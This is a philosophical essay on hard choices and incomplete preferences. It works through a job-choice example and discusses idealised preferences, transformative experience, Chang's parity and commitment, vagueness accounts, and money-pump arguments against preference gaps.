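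Dietrich and List reject the description an economist might prefer, that her underlying preferences never changed and she merely learned something. Learning, as economists usually model it, requires the agent to have already given some probability to whatever she learns, which rules out things she was not aware of. Such a learner would also never need to protect herself from her own future preferences, yet people do this. Someone fighting an alcohol addiction, for example, may stay out of a bar because he expects to be tempted once inside.

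With a model like this, a researcher could explain almost any choice after the fact by supposing that the right properties were salient. To make the model testable, the researcher has to add an assumption about salience or the weighing relation. For example, if no more than three properties can be salient at once, an agent can never sort her options into more than eight levels.

### What one would want if informed and reflective

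Some changes in what an agent wants look like improvements and others look like lapses. To tell them apart, many subjectivists ask what she would want under better conditions. Williams does this to a small degree when he disregards an agent's desire to drink something she doesn't realise is petrol. Others go further and ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, imagined every outcome vividly and reasoned without error. Her current preference can then be wrong, but by a standard that still depends on her. If her idealised self would want her to take A, she can discover a preference for A that she has never felt.

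Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied this idea to humanity as a whole and proposed it as the goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had gone further in growing up together. It would act on these wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky expected that some predictions would not yield a single answer, and called it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wishes were unpredictable or random.

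In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this problem is widespread. There are many ways to make a person more informed and reflective, they can lead to different values, and nothing seems to single out one of them as correct. Suppose the agent with two offers could either read the best arguments about money and happiness or live through a realistic simulation of a year in each job. After the reading, she would put a weight of 0.43 on pay, and job B would be ahead by 6.14 to 5.72. After the simulation, she would put a weight of 0.57 on pay, and job A would be ahead by 6.28 to 5.86. Both procedures would improve her understanding, so she can't choose between them on that basis.

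She could choose a procedure based on her own attitudes. For example, she may trust experience more than argument, and so prefer the simulation. But her attitudes towards the procedures may be as poorly informed as her attitudes towards the jobs. If she tries to idealise her attitudes towards the procedures as well, she again has to choose a procedure.

Another reply is that all reasonable procedures would lead to the same result if they ran long enough. This is plausible for some desires, since any procedure that corrects the false belief about the petrol will remove the desire to drink it. It is much less plausible for the trade-off between pay and interesting work, because two people can understand everything about both jobs and still prefer different ones.

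A subjectivist could also accept that idealisation sometimes gives no answer. On this view, job A is better for her if every acceptable idealisation procedure would lead her to prefer it, and neither job is better for her if the procedures lead to different preferences. This reply has the same structure as the range of admissible weights, and it seems the most defensible of the replies. It explains why she has a gap in her preferences, but it doesn't help her close it.

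Carlsmith concludes that people can't leave all their decisions to an idealised self. Someone who keeps asking what a wiser version of them would want must eventually decide which version to listen to, and this decision is not a discovery about what they already value. He still thinks it is useful to imagine what such versions would say and treat it as advice.

### Choices that change the chooser

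Idealisation also assumes that the agent can learn what each option would be like before she chooses. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices don't allow this. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one. Vampires may say they love it, but becoming a vampire changes what people care about, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence about whether it would suit someone who is still human. Paul thinks having a first child is similar in both respects.

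The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier described such decisions as involving an "Old Person", who makes the choice, and a "New Person", who lives with it. The two have different core beliefs and desires, and there may be no neutral standpoint from which to judge the decision.

Changing jobs is less dramatic but can have the same effect. Suppose the agent's weight on pay would be 0.58 after a year in job A and 0.42 after a year in job B. She would then rank A ahead by 6.32 to 5.84 if she had taken A, and B ahead by 6.16 to 5.68 if she had taken B. She would be glad of her choice either way, so her later satisfaction would not show that she chose correctly. A year of high pay might instead make her care less about money, and a year of interesting but badly paid work might make her care more, so that she would regret whichever job she took.

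Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to find out who they would become. This may help someone choosing between a new life and their current one. It is less useful to an agent choosing between two new jobs, unless she is more curious about one of her possible future selves than the other.

Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. In a simple version of this, each job's score is a weighted average of its score from the later self who holds it, which is 6.32 for A and 6.16 for B, and its score from the agent's present self. This assumes that the two later selves' scores are comparable. Because her present weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, A comes out ahead at all of them only if her later self's score counts for more than about 79% of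 the average. If it counts for less, she still has a preference gap. Her values may not determine how much a later self should count, just as they don't determine how much pay should count against interesting work.

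## Chang's account of creating a reason by commitment

Subjectivists think an agent settles a preference by discovering or changing what she wants. Ruth Chang thinks an agent can also settle it by committing, which means putting her will behind a feature of one of the jobs, such as the pay at job A. This gives her a reason she did not have before, even if her desires stay the same. Chang thinks commitment works only when the options are on a par, so that neither is better.

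### Differences that favour neither option

Two options are on a par when the difference in value between them is greater than zero but favours neither. *Hard Choices* sorts differences in value by whether they favour one side and whether they are greater than zero:

| How two things compare | Does the difference favour one? | Is it greater than zero? | Example, for taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud |
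| Equally good | No | No | Lemon sorbet and itself |
| On a par | No | Yes | Lemon sorbet and apple pie |

The last row has no equivalent for length. If two planks differ in length, one of them is longer. Chang thinks parity seems puzzling because people assume that value has the same structure as length. But the pleasure of eating sorbet has a quality (tart and refreshing) as well as an amount, and so does the pleasure of eating pie. When a difference depends on both quality and amount, Chang sees no reason to assume that it must either favour one side or be zero.

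Chang argues that options are on a par if they differ greatly in quality but lie in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is outside the neighbourhood of a generous slice of pie, so the pie is better, but a proper bowl of sorbet is inside it. A teacher might give a B both to an original but undeveloped essay and to a polished one that only repeats what the class covered, and think neither is better. Chang admits that one of two such essays might be better, and says that in that case a B is too broad a category to mark out the neighbourhood. This makes her condition hard to apply, because a teacher who can't tell whether one essay is better also can't tell whether a B is narrow enough. The small-improvement test is still needed to show that the essays aren't equal.

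Parity is symmetric, so if job A is on a par with job B, then B is on a par with A. It is irreflexive because the difference between a thing and itself is zero, so nothing is on a par with itself. It is also nontransitive. Job A with the modest raise is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A as it stands, but A with the raise is better than A without it, so those two are not on a par. Being equally good is also symmetric, but unlike parity, it is reflexive and transitive.

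Parity also means that an option can be better in one respect and no worse in any other without being better overall. Suppose a legal career pays better than a philosophical one and is on a par with it in every other respect. The legal career is then no worse in any respect, since "no worse" includes being on a par, but the two careers may still be on a par overall.

The range of weights gives a rough picture of this. B leads by 0.6 at one end of the range and A leads by 0.6 at the other, so the difference has no single direction and isn't zero either. Someone who thinks the jobs are incomparable could accept the same picture. Chang's reasons for calling them comparable concern action. If two options are equally good, a rational agent picks one. If they are truly incomparable, Chang thinks that practical reason gives no guidance, and the person can only "plump" for one, acting outside rational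 agency. Since people choose careers as rational agents, she concludes that the careers must be comparable. This won't persuade Raz, who thinks that people can choose rationally among incomparable options.

### How a commitment creates a reason

Objectivists trace reasons to the value of the options, subjectivists to what the agent wants, and Kant and his modern followers to the agent's will. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang argues that reasons for action have more than one source. Given reasons are those an agent has independently of any act of will, whether they come from the value of the options or from her desires. Will-based reasons exist because she has committed to something. Chang later called this view hybrid voluntarism.

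For the agent with two offers, it works like this:

1. Her given reasons for taking A and for taking B are on a par.
2. She puts her will behind a feature of one job, say the financial security that A would bring.
3. That feature becomes a will-based reason for her to take A.
4. Taking her given and will-based reasons together, she may now have most reason to take A.

Chang says "may" because the new reason might not be strong enough. Suppose that committing to financial security adds a bonus to A's overall score and doesn't change the range of weights. With a bonus of 0.3, B is still ahead by 6.2 to 5.9 at a weight of 0.4, and A is ahead by 6.7 to 5.8 at a weight of 0.6, so the jobs remain on a par. With a bonus of 0.8, A is ahead at both weights, by 6.4 to 6.2 and by 7.2 to 5.8, so the jobs are no longer on a par. If the first commitment leaves the jobs on a par, Chang allows the agent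 to create further reasons.

Chang argues that the agent doesn't count financial security twice when she commits to it, even though it was already a given reason for taking A, because reasons differ by their source as well as their content. Adding the gravitational and electromagnetic forces that an apple exerts on another object doesn't count the apple twice. Similarly, financial security can be a reason because it is valuable and a further reason because she has put her will behind it.

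A person could also commit to something that previously had no bearing on her choice. In Chang's example, someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist might take the secret delight of wearing sequins, or a cousin's whim, as her reason for joining the circus.

A person's given reasons limit which reasons she can create. Samuel Clarke argued against Thomas Hobbes that reasons would be arbitrary if the will could create them. A Mafioso could then give himself a reason to kill his enemies by willing one. Chang answers that he can't, because his given reasons not to kill them are stronger, and people can create reasons only when their given reasons don't settle the choice.

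This limit has to be a separate rule, because the size of the bonus doesn't guarantee it. If A scored only 6 for pay, making it ineligible, a bonus of 0.8 would still put A ahead by 6.0 to 5.8 at a weight of 0.6. Chang's account rules this out, because committing to A's pay adds nothing as long as B is better. The rule also implies that a tiny pay cut, moving A's pay score from just above 7 to just below it, would take away the agent's power to create a reason for A. This seems abrupt, though it might seem less so if the range has vague boundaries.

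### Commitments, promises, plans and drift

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) develops the idea through personal relationships. Suppose you are casually seeing a man called Harry, who is in hospital and heavily sedated. You notice that his bedpan is full and no nurses are around. You may see this as the nurses' problem if you aren't committed to him, but as an urgent reason to empty the bedpan yourself if you are. Chang thinks this difference arises because, in committing to Harry, you willed his interests to be reasons for you.

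Committing to someone differs from making him a promise. A promise needs somebody to receive it, whereas you can commit to Harry, or to learning the piano, without anyone knowing. A promise also gives you a reason under an existing principle, roughly that people have a reason to do what they have promised to do. On Chang's account, your commitment to Harry itself makes his interests a special reason for you.

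A commitment differs from a plan, which is an intention to do something. Someone who commits to Harry need not intend anything in particular, and may never have thought about changing his bedpans. Commitment also differs from what decision theorists call resolute choice, which means deciding on a plan in light of one's past choices and then sticking to it. A commitment needn't take the past into account and doesn't bind the future. A person can commit to Harry after a casual fling and withdraw the commitment the next moment.

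Chang argues that a commitment can matter even though people can easily withdraw it, because withdrawing it doesn't undo its effects. If Harry has come to rely on you, or if you have married him, you may have reason to make amends or pay alimony after you withdraw. A teenager's commitment to a distant celebrity has no such effects, and Chang thinks it is right that the teenager can drop it without consequences. By this standard, the agent with two offers can drop her commitment to financial security with almost no consequences until she acts on it, for instance by signing a contract or taking out a mortgage.

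She may also take a job without committing to anything, which Chang calls drifting. Someone drifts into law if she chooses it intentionally, but only because it is the easiest path or would please her parents, and she doesn't stand behind either consideration. Chang writes that "law schools are populated with drifters." Drifting is still rational, because the given reasons don't favour the other option.

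### Why Chang thinks the will is the source

Chang's argument that commitments create reasons, and don't merely trigger existing ones, has three steps:

1. Committing is not a matter of believing, desiring, feeling, valuing, intending or planning. It involves willing something to be a reason.
2. Anyone who wills something to be a reason presupposes that she can succeed, just as someone who stipulates what a word means presupposes that she can give it that meaning.
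3. It is very implausible that some principle independent of the will gives people reasons on condition that they do something which presupposes that they can create reasons.

She concludes that if commitments change people's reasons, they do so by being the source of new ones.

Chang supports the first step by ruling out other accounts of what a commitment is. She argues that it isn't a belief or a desire, because people can decide to commit, but they can't decide to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, even for a million dollars, or come to want something just by deciding to want it. She also argues that it isn't an endorsement of one's own desires. If it were, you would be emptying Harry's bedpan because you had willed that your desires be effective, which she calls the mock commitment of a narcissist. People can also be committed to things they have no desire to do, like the middle-aged man who hates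 his morning exercises but does them anyway.

The closest rival to Chang's account appeals to a policy of treating Harry's interests as reasons. Chang argues that this fails because if his interests aren't reasons, you are knowingly giving them weight they don't have, and if they are, the policy doesn't explain why.

In the second step, Chang compares making a commitment with coining a word. Chang stipulates that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", and from then on it does. But presupposing success doesn't guarantee it, since someone who casts a spell also presupposes that spells can work. Chang's conclusion is therefore conditional, describing how commitments would change people's reasons if they changed them at all. To believe that they do, we have to rely on cases like Harry's, where a sceptic could say that your growing affection changed your reasons, rather than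 your commitment.

A critic of the third step could say that coining a word works only because a general practice lets speakers introduce new words. Commitments might similarly work through a general principle, such as that people have reason to continue projects they have taken on. In her later paper *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang considers explanations that appeal to the norms of a practice, normative principles, human interests or values, and finds them inadequate because they don't explain how willing could give people a special freedom to determine their own reasons. A critic who doubts that people have this freedom will not see that as a failure.

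### The bootstrapping objection

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention can't by itself give you a reason to act. Otherwise people could bootstrap a reason to do anything just by intending to do it. Chang accepts this. If you intend to cut off your thumb at noon, following through may be consistent, but you still have no reason to do it. She uses the point to show that commitments aren't intentions. But it also raises the question of why, on her account, willing job A's pay to be a reason can give the agent a reason to take the job when intending to take it can't.

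Part of Chang's answer is that the agent wills a consideration to be a reason and does not simply will herself to take the job. Willing an option doesn't always strengthen the case for it. Her 2009 paper describes a choice between betraying a friend and causing a stranger pain. If you will that the stranger suffer, you may have less reason to choose that option, since willing someone's suffering can make it worse.

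A better answer to the objection is that people can create reasons only when their given reasons are on a par. Nobody's given reasons for keeping a thumb and for cutting it off are on a par, so nobody can create a reason to cut one off. Elson points out that this helps only with the worry about terrible reasons, and does little for someone who doubts that people can create any reasons just by willing them.

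That doubt is reasonable, because these reasons are easy to escape. If the agent commits to A's pay and then feels drawn to B, she can withdraw the commitment and take B without going against any reason. She does something wrong only if she takes B while she is still committed to A's pay and so still has most reason to take A. This is a real constraint, similar to the one a weak-willed person violates, but it is weaker than what people usually mean when they say someone ought to take a job.

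Wang raises a different bootstrapping objection, that a mistake can turn a mere desire into an "ought". Suppose B is the better job but the agent would rather have A. She carelessly misses a deadline, which makes B's offer worse and puts the two jobs on a par. If she then commits to a feature of A, she may make it true that she ought to take the job she wanted all along. Chang could reply that mistakes often change what people ought to do. Someone who carelessly misses a train ought to catch the next one, even if that is the train he wanted to take. If the agent's mistake was instead to believe that the jobs were on a par when B was better, then on Chang's account she created no reason, because her power to create reasons depends on how her given reasons actually compare. The drawback of this reply is that the agent can be wrong about whether she has created a reason.

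Wang also argues that the active role Chang gives agents is less active than it sounds, because they don't control whether they have it or whether they play it. Chang would grant that nobody can decide whether their given reasons are on a par, and she thinks that freedom within such limits is the only kind worth having. But she would reject the claim that agents don't control whether they play the role, since her 2013 paper's first requirement for any account of commitment is that people can decide to commit. Wang could then ask what guides that decision when given reasons don't settle what to do, but the same question applies to how people change their desires on his own account.

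Chang and Wang's underlying disagreement is about desire. Chang accepts that desires can provide given reasons, so she could agree that the jobs are on a par because of what the agent wants. But unlike Wang, she thinks the agent can come to have more reason for something without coming to want it more. The man who hates his morning exercises is meant to show this, though an internalist like Wang will say that he wants to be healthy.

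### The argument from continued deliberation

People often keep thinking about a choice after concluding that neither option is better. Chang's 2009 paper treats this as evidence that deliberation can create reasons. Suppose you have investigated careers in philosophy and on the trapeze from every angle, and you are practically certain that your reasons favour neither. You still wouldn't just take one, as you might take one of two cans of soup. It seems sensible to go on deliberating in the hope of concluding that you have most reason to choose one of them. Elson sets out the argument in five premises:

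1. Sometimes our reasons run out.
2. When they do, we often keep deliberating.
3. We often regard this as rational, though we would not if one option were better or the two were equally good.
4. The best explanation is that deliberating in these cases isn't a waste of time.
5. The best explanation of that is that deliberating can include creating reasons.

Elson adds that Chang means the argument to be suggestive rather than decisive. Elson rejects the third premise. While planning a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance, kept searching, and eventually bought the policy he had found first. He believed all along that it was the best, but he wasn't certain, and the extra search made him more confident that he wasn't wasting money. So it can be rational to keep deliberating when one option seems better.

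Chang's paper, written before Elson's, already separates this kind of deliberation from the kind that interests her. She compares the first kind to checking one's sums, and grants that it makes sense when someone isn't sure how her reasons compare. Her argument is about people who are practically certain that their reasons have run out, whereas Elson could still have found a cheaper policy.

In Elson's next case, a prisoner has an hour to wait before he can escape. His only options are to hit a guard with a flowerpot or lock the guard in the bathroom, and he is certain that using the flowerpot would be better. Elson thinks it is not irrational for him to keep deliberating even though he is certain, since he has nothing urgent to do and can reassure himself and plan for things going wrong.

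Chang replies in a footnote that deliberating after reasons have run out is appropriate because of the question the person is trying to answer, and not because it does the person good, which is what sometimes makes wishful thinking appropriate. The person choosing a career is still asking which option to choose, but the prisoner no longer is, so the two are doing different things even if we call both of them deliberating.

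This reply seems right about the prisoner, but it makes the argument depend heavily on practical certainty. Elson thinks that certainty strong enough to make it pointless to reconsider how the reasons compare is rare in hard choices. Most people agonising over two careers probably suspect that they have missed something, so we can explain their behaviour without supposing that they create reasons. Even those who are certain might be working out or changing what they want, as subjectivists think.

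Elson also describes two bunches of bananas at the same price, one in slightly better condition and the other bigger. Neither is better overall, but it would be silly to get out a notebook and a food scale. So it isn't always rational to keep deliberating when neither option is better. Chang agrees, and gives the example of choosing between chicken pot pie and roast squab for dinner. She and Elson explain such cases differently. Elson thinks deliberation is rational when its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and more thought about bananas isn't worth the time. Chang thinks careers, unlike most dinners, help to make someone the particular rational agent she is, though a chef might have good reason to deliberate about dinner.

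We can compare these explanations using an expensive choice that has nothing to do with who someone is. Suppose two house insurance policies each cost thousands of pounds, and the buyer is practically certain that they are on a par. It seems pointless for her to spend another evening comparing them, though it would seem natural if she were choosing between two careers. This favours Chang's explanation over one that appeals only to the stakes. But Elson can say that the buyer has little left to learn about the policies, while someone choosing a career can always imagine her future in more detail. His explanation is also simpler, since everyone accepts that deliberation has drawbacks and benefits. The deliberation argument therefore gives hybrid voluntarism only modest support.

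### May a coin settle a hard choice?

*Hard Choices* also uses coin tosses as evidence. Chang argues that if two careers were equally good, it would be rational to choose between them by flipping a coin, and since it isn't, they are not equally good. She objects on similar grounds to philosophers who think it is indeterminate which career is better. She argues that their view would make an arbitrary choice always rational, and hard choices would not be hard.

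But Chang also says that a choice is hard because of how the options compare, so even trivial choices can be hard in her sense. Two toasters, two haircuts or two desserts can be on a par. Tossing a coin between toasters is clearly fine, and her 2009 paper accepts that people may simply pick one of two dinners when their reasons have run out. So parity alone does not make it wrong to toss a coin.

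Chang's account of drifting makes the claim harder to defend even for careers. She holds that someone who goes into law because it is the easiest path has chosen rationally. It is hard to see why tossing a coin would be worse. If the coin comes up A and the agent takes A without putting her will behind any feature of it, she has drifted into the job without going against any of her reasons.

Chang could retreat to the weaker claim that equally good options leave a rational agent nothing to do except pick, whereas options on a par also let her commit. Someone who tosses a coin over her career then passes up a chance to help determine who she is, which may be a reason to regret the toss but doesn't make it irrational. The weaker claim fits the toaster case, because few people want their choice of toaster to help determine who they are. It also means that people's reluctance to toss a coin doesn't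 show that their options are on a par. Sartre's student might refuse to toss one because the stakes are so high, or because his mother would be hurt to learn that he had.

### What the agent discovers and what she creates

On Chang's account, the agent with two offers can discover that her given reasons are on a par, and she can be wrong about this. If she commits to financial security, she creates a will-based reason to take A, which may give her most reason to take A. Her commitment doesn't change how the jobs compare on her given reasons. Another person with the same given reasons could commit to the interesting work at B, and the two would then have most reason to take different jobs.

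By committing, a person also creates part of what Chang calls her rational identity, which is determined by what she has most reason to do across all the choices she might face. Chang distinguishes this from how a person sees herself. A woman may think of herself as shy and retiring even though she has most reason to go bungee jumping.

If the agent now ranks A first, she has constructed that preference, because only her commitment fixed its content. But once she has committed, there is a correct answer about which job she has most reason to take, and her preference matches it. Someone who tosses a coin and sticks with the result has no such reason to rank A first, unless she also commits to something about A.

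This verdict can change depending on when the agent committed. Chang thinks that people sometimes commit without noticing. Over several years, more and more of your long-term plans may involve Harry, until you would give him a kidney if he needed one, even though you never consciously decided to commit to him. The agent with two offers might have committed to financial security in the same way long before either offer arrived. If so, she already had a will-based reason for taking A, and when she works out that she prefers A, she discovers a preference that an earlier act of will had fixed. She may not be able to tell by introspection whether she has just made the commitment or has only now noticed it.

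## Deflationary accounts, on which nothing is settled

Chang allows that someone can drift into a job, taking it without putting her will behind any of its features. Deflationists think something like this is all that normally happens when an agent has no preference. The agent with two offers takes job A because she has to take one. Her admissible weights still run from 0.4 to 0.6 afterwards, so she has made a choice without discovering or constructing a preference.

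### Picking

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. As Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), they held that someone who is indifferent between two options, or has a preference gap between them, can pick one but not choose it. A shopper, for example, picks one of two identical tins of soup. On the simplest deflationary account, people can pick careers too, although they usually think for much longer first.

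Elson discusses an argument from Raz that, if correct, would make picking rare. It holds that having to choose makes people concentrate, and they then realise (or think they realise) that they want one option more. Elson says he often takes an option without coming to want it more, and can see afterwards that the other would have suited his wants just as well. This is one person's introspection, and other people may well find that having to choose changes what they want. But it is enough to show that someone can choose an option without coming to prefer it.

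Picking describes what the agent does when her values leave a choice open. It doesn't explain why they leave it open.

### Vagueness about which job is better

John Broome and Elson think that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so job A may be neither clearly better than job B nor clearly not better. Elson develops this view using supervaluation, on which a claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. For the two jobs, each admissible weight is one way of making "better" precise.

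| Claim | Weight on pay 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | False | False | True | Neither |
| A with the modest raise is better than B | False | True | True | Neither |
| A with the modest raise is better than A without it | True | True | True | True |
| One of the jobs is at least as good as the other | True | True | True | True |

The last row is surprising because it is true that one job is at least as good as the other, but not true of either job that it is at least as good. Baldness works the same way. Every way of making "bald" precise sets some minimum number of hairs for not being bald, so it is true that there is such a number, but not true of any particular number that it is the minimum. Elson therefore accepts that there is a complete ranking of the jobs and says it is indeterminate which ranking is correct, whereas Raz thinks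 the ranking itself has a gap.

This lets Elson keep most of the rationalism that Raz rejects. Rational people still do what they take the strongest reasons to support, but it is often indeterminate what that is.

Elson gives two arguments that either job is then acceptable. First, if the agent takes A, a critic can't truly say that she should have taken B, because it isn't true that B is better. The critic could fault her only if she turned down both jobs for a clearly worse one. Second, Elson imagines someone walking along a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and saying whether each one is tall. Her answer has to change from "no" to "yes" somewhere among the borderline cases, and nobody could fault her for changing it at one man rather than the next. Elson notes that the philosopher Susanna Rinard instead thinks that whether each option is permissible is itself indeterminate.

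An agent can take job A without making her values any more precise. Her choice doesn't make A the better job, just as describing a man of borderline height as tall doesn't make him tall.

### Preference as a pattern in choice

Another kind of deflationist defines preference by behaviour. If a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, then a person with a stable pattern has nothing left to settle, however undecided she feels. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that preferences in the psychological sense naturally seem incomplete, while preferences defined by choice do not. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people have often defended completeness on the grounds that everyone eventually chooses. It replies that a theory of people's tastes should allow for indecision, even if a theory of consistent choice need not.

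But having to choose doesn't make people's preferences complete, even on a behavioural definition, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems*. Suppose someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. The small-improvement test works on choices too, so it can help distinguish indifference from a preference gap. If her choices stay mixed after someone adds a dollar to the egg, they show the pattern of a preference gap.

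Redefining the terms doesn't remove the gap either. According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, Leonard Savage chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete, since nobody can prefer each of two options to the other. But it isn't transitive for the two jobs. A with the raise is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to plain A, but A with the raise *is* preferred to plain A.

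So preferences can have gaps on a behavioural definition, but there is nothing behind the pattern of choices for the agent to get right or wrong. This is hard to accept for a choice like a career, which most people make only a few times. Nearly all of the pattern consists of choices the agent would have made in situations that never arose, and her attitudes are the obvious explanation for those choices. The definition also implies that someone who has committed to job A's pay and someone who stays there out of inertia have the same preference, as long as they would make the same choices.

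### Changing one's reasons by ordinary means

Elson also offers a version of his view for people who think all reasons come from desires. A house hunter may want both a comfortable place to read and a short commute, but there may be no fact about how many extra minutes on the train she would accept for another square metre. Her desires are imprecise, so it is indeterminate which house she has most reason to buy.

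On this view, people can change their reasons by changing their desires, but only by ordinary causal means. Someone who wants a reason to eat vegan food could try hypnosis, or think hard about what happens on industrial farms. The results are unpredictable. They may just get used to the thought of the farms. Someone who moves to the countryside may learn to love it or come to hate commuting, and which one happens could depend on whether an obnoxious neighbour catches the same train.

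Chang's commitment, by contrast, needs no change in desire, but it works only when the given reasons are on a par. Elson's version has no such fixed limit. Suppose A scored only 6 for pay, so that B was ahead at every admissible weight. According to Elson, the agent ought not to see a therapist who would make her care more about money, because she would then be more likely to take the worse job. But if she went anyway and ended up giving pay a weight of 0.8, A would lead by 5.6 to 5.4, and she would then have most reason to take it.

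When it is indeterminate which of two jobs is better, a person choosing between them may see a therapist who strengthens her desire for either one. Unlike Wang, Elson treats changing one's desires as optional, and a definite answer may not be worth the therapy.

### Why people agonise

If either job is acceptable, it is hard to see why anyone would agonize over the choice. Elson makes the general point that deliberation can have benefits of its own, and he adds two explanations that depend on vagueness. First, it may be unclear whether more thought is worthwhile, because that depends on how the agent values her time against what is at stake, which may be as vague as how she values pay against interesting work. Second, it may be unclear whether her choice is a borderline case at all.

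The other explanation is that apparent deliberation may be puzzlement. If you had to choose the shortest tall man in a crowded room, and each extra millimetre of height cost you a pound, you would probably hesitate for some time and then pick one of the borderline men more or less arbitrarily. The result would be no better than if you had picked one straight away, but hesitating wouldn't be irrational.

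These explanations show why people may go on deliberating. In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) argues that deflationists also need to explain why people sometimes *have to* deliberate. Tenenbaum distinguishes this need from the pain of a choice. A patient who will die unless a surgeon removes his arm faces a terrible choice, but he doesn't need to think about it for long. A complicated tax return takes a lot of thought and causes little grief. Deflationists can easily explain why giving up a good job is painful, but it is harder for them to explain why it would be wrong to give one up without thinking.

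In Tenenbaum's main example, a professor called Mary has advised many colleagues about whether to retire early. She has heard each of them out and has always concluded that neither option was better. When her own turn comes, she has no reason to think she is different, so she is practically certain that neither option is better for her. It would still be bizarre for her to pick one on that basis without considering the merits of each. When she does consider them, she will probably think about her students and her new grandchild. An investor who is almost sure that bonds are a better bet than bitcoin instead spends any further time checking her sums and sources.

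Tenenbaum argues that the vagueness view makes this more puzzling. If Mary knows that it is vague which option is better, more thought about her grandchild gives her no basis for favouring one way of making "better" precise. Chang's account has a related problem. Mary's given reasons are on a par, so they don't settle which commitment she should make. Deciding what to commit to must then be quite unlike the ordinary weighing of pros and cons that she seems to need.

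Tenenbaum's own explanation starts from Kant's idea that acting rationally means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Suppose a menu offers raw broccoli, which is very healthy but not tasty, a cheese soufflé, which is very tasty but not healthy, and asparagus soup, which is fairly tasty and fairly healthy. Whether the soup is a good choice depends on why the diner orders it. It makes sense to order it in order to eat something both tasty and healthy, but not just for the taste, because the soufflé tastes better.

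The same idea explains a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. You can save one of two boxes from a fire. One contains a portrait of your grandmother and the other your son's yearbook, and you prefer neither. If you know that $100 is attached to the box with the portrait, you may still save the yearbook. But if you don't know which box is which, you should take the one with the money. Your only reason to take the other box is then the chance that it contains the yearbook, and the box with the money is just as likely to contain it.

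Mary therefore knows that there is some good way of choosing to retire early, but not that her own way is good. Suppose she retires to be near her family in Minnesota, having missed an announcement that staff can now work from anywhere. She could have moved there, kept her job and had more money, so she retired for a bad reason. If she had retired to write a novel, which the job would have left her no time for, her reason would have been good. Similarly, the agent with two offers might take job A because it leaves some of her weekends free. If job B leaves more of them free, her choice is acceptable but her reason is bad, and she could have avoided the mistake by thinking more.

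This is a better answer to the objection than Elson's, because it gives people something to get right even when neither option is better. It also explains why some important choices need little thought. The choice between saving the portrait and saving the yearbook is important to you, but your reason for saving either is already clear.

Tenenbaum admits, though, to having no conclusive argument for the Kantian condition. Elson could also say that Mary should deliberate simply because her colleagues' cases are poor evidence about how much she would miss teaching. And Tenenbaum's account is only partly deflationary, because Tenenbaum thinks that people's ends are never fully specific and that people specify them further as they pursue them. A woman who retires to write, for example, has to work out what a writer's life will be like for her, and this changes what she has reason to do next.

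### A money pump for preference gaps

Deflationists think that people can leave their preference gaps open indefinitely. The standard objection is that someone with gaps can make a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own lights. The agent with two offers might do it like this:

1. She holds job A with the modest raise. Its pay score is 8.5.
2. She has no preference between that job and B, so she swaps it for B.
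3. She has no preference between B and plain A, so when A's employer offers to take her back without the raise, she swaps again.

She started with job A at a pay score of 8.5 and now has the same job at 8. She prefers the job she started with at every admissible weight, and she could have kept it by doing nothing. Chang described a case with this structure in 1997.

The agent is free to refuse both swaps or to stop at B, so anyone hoping to profit from her would be taking a risk. But neither swap goes against her preferences, so if she makes both, it is hard to say where she went wrong.

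Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding an agent to take any option she ranks below one she has already turned down. When the agent swaps A with the raise for B, she turns down a job that she ranks above plain A, so the rule stops her from taking plain A later, and she keeps B. Keeping B doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer plain A to B.

Thornley argues that the rule never requires anyone to act against a preference, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the rule did require this of someone who has turned down X and must now take Y or Z. The rule forbids Y because she ranks it below X, which leaves her with Z, and she ranks Z below Y. By transitivity, she also ranks Z below X. But then she could have foreseen that turning down X would lead only to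 options she ranked lower, so she would have kept X.

Gustafsson thinks the mistake comes earlier. His argument has six steps:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so it is irrational to make both swaps.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational. A with the raise is no longer available by then, so only the agent's preferences between B and plain A should matter.
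4. So if she makes both swaps, the first is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually goes on to do.
6. So the first swap is irrational even if she would refuse the second.

Gustafsson uses this result as a premise in a further argument that rational preferences have to be complete.

The dispute is over step 3. Gustafsson regards the lost raise as a sunk cost, like the price of a theatre ticket someone has already bought. But people who honour sunk costs usually give up something they would prefer, as when a man sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive, though he would rather be at home. The agent who refuses plain A because she once turned down something better gives up nothing she prefers, so it is hard to see what is wrong with letting the past decide. The conclusion in step 6 is also hard to believe. If she takes B and is certain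 that she will stay there, she ends up in a job she does not rank below any other she was offered, yet Gustafsson still has to call her irrational. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, and that the argument fails if her past choices can matter in the way step 3 rules out.

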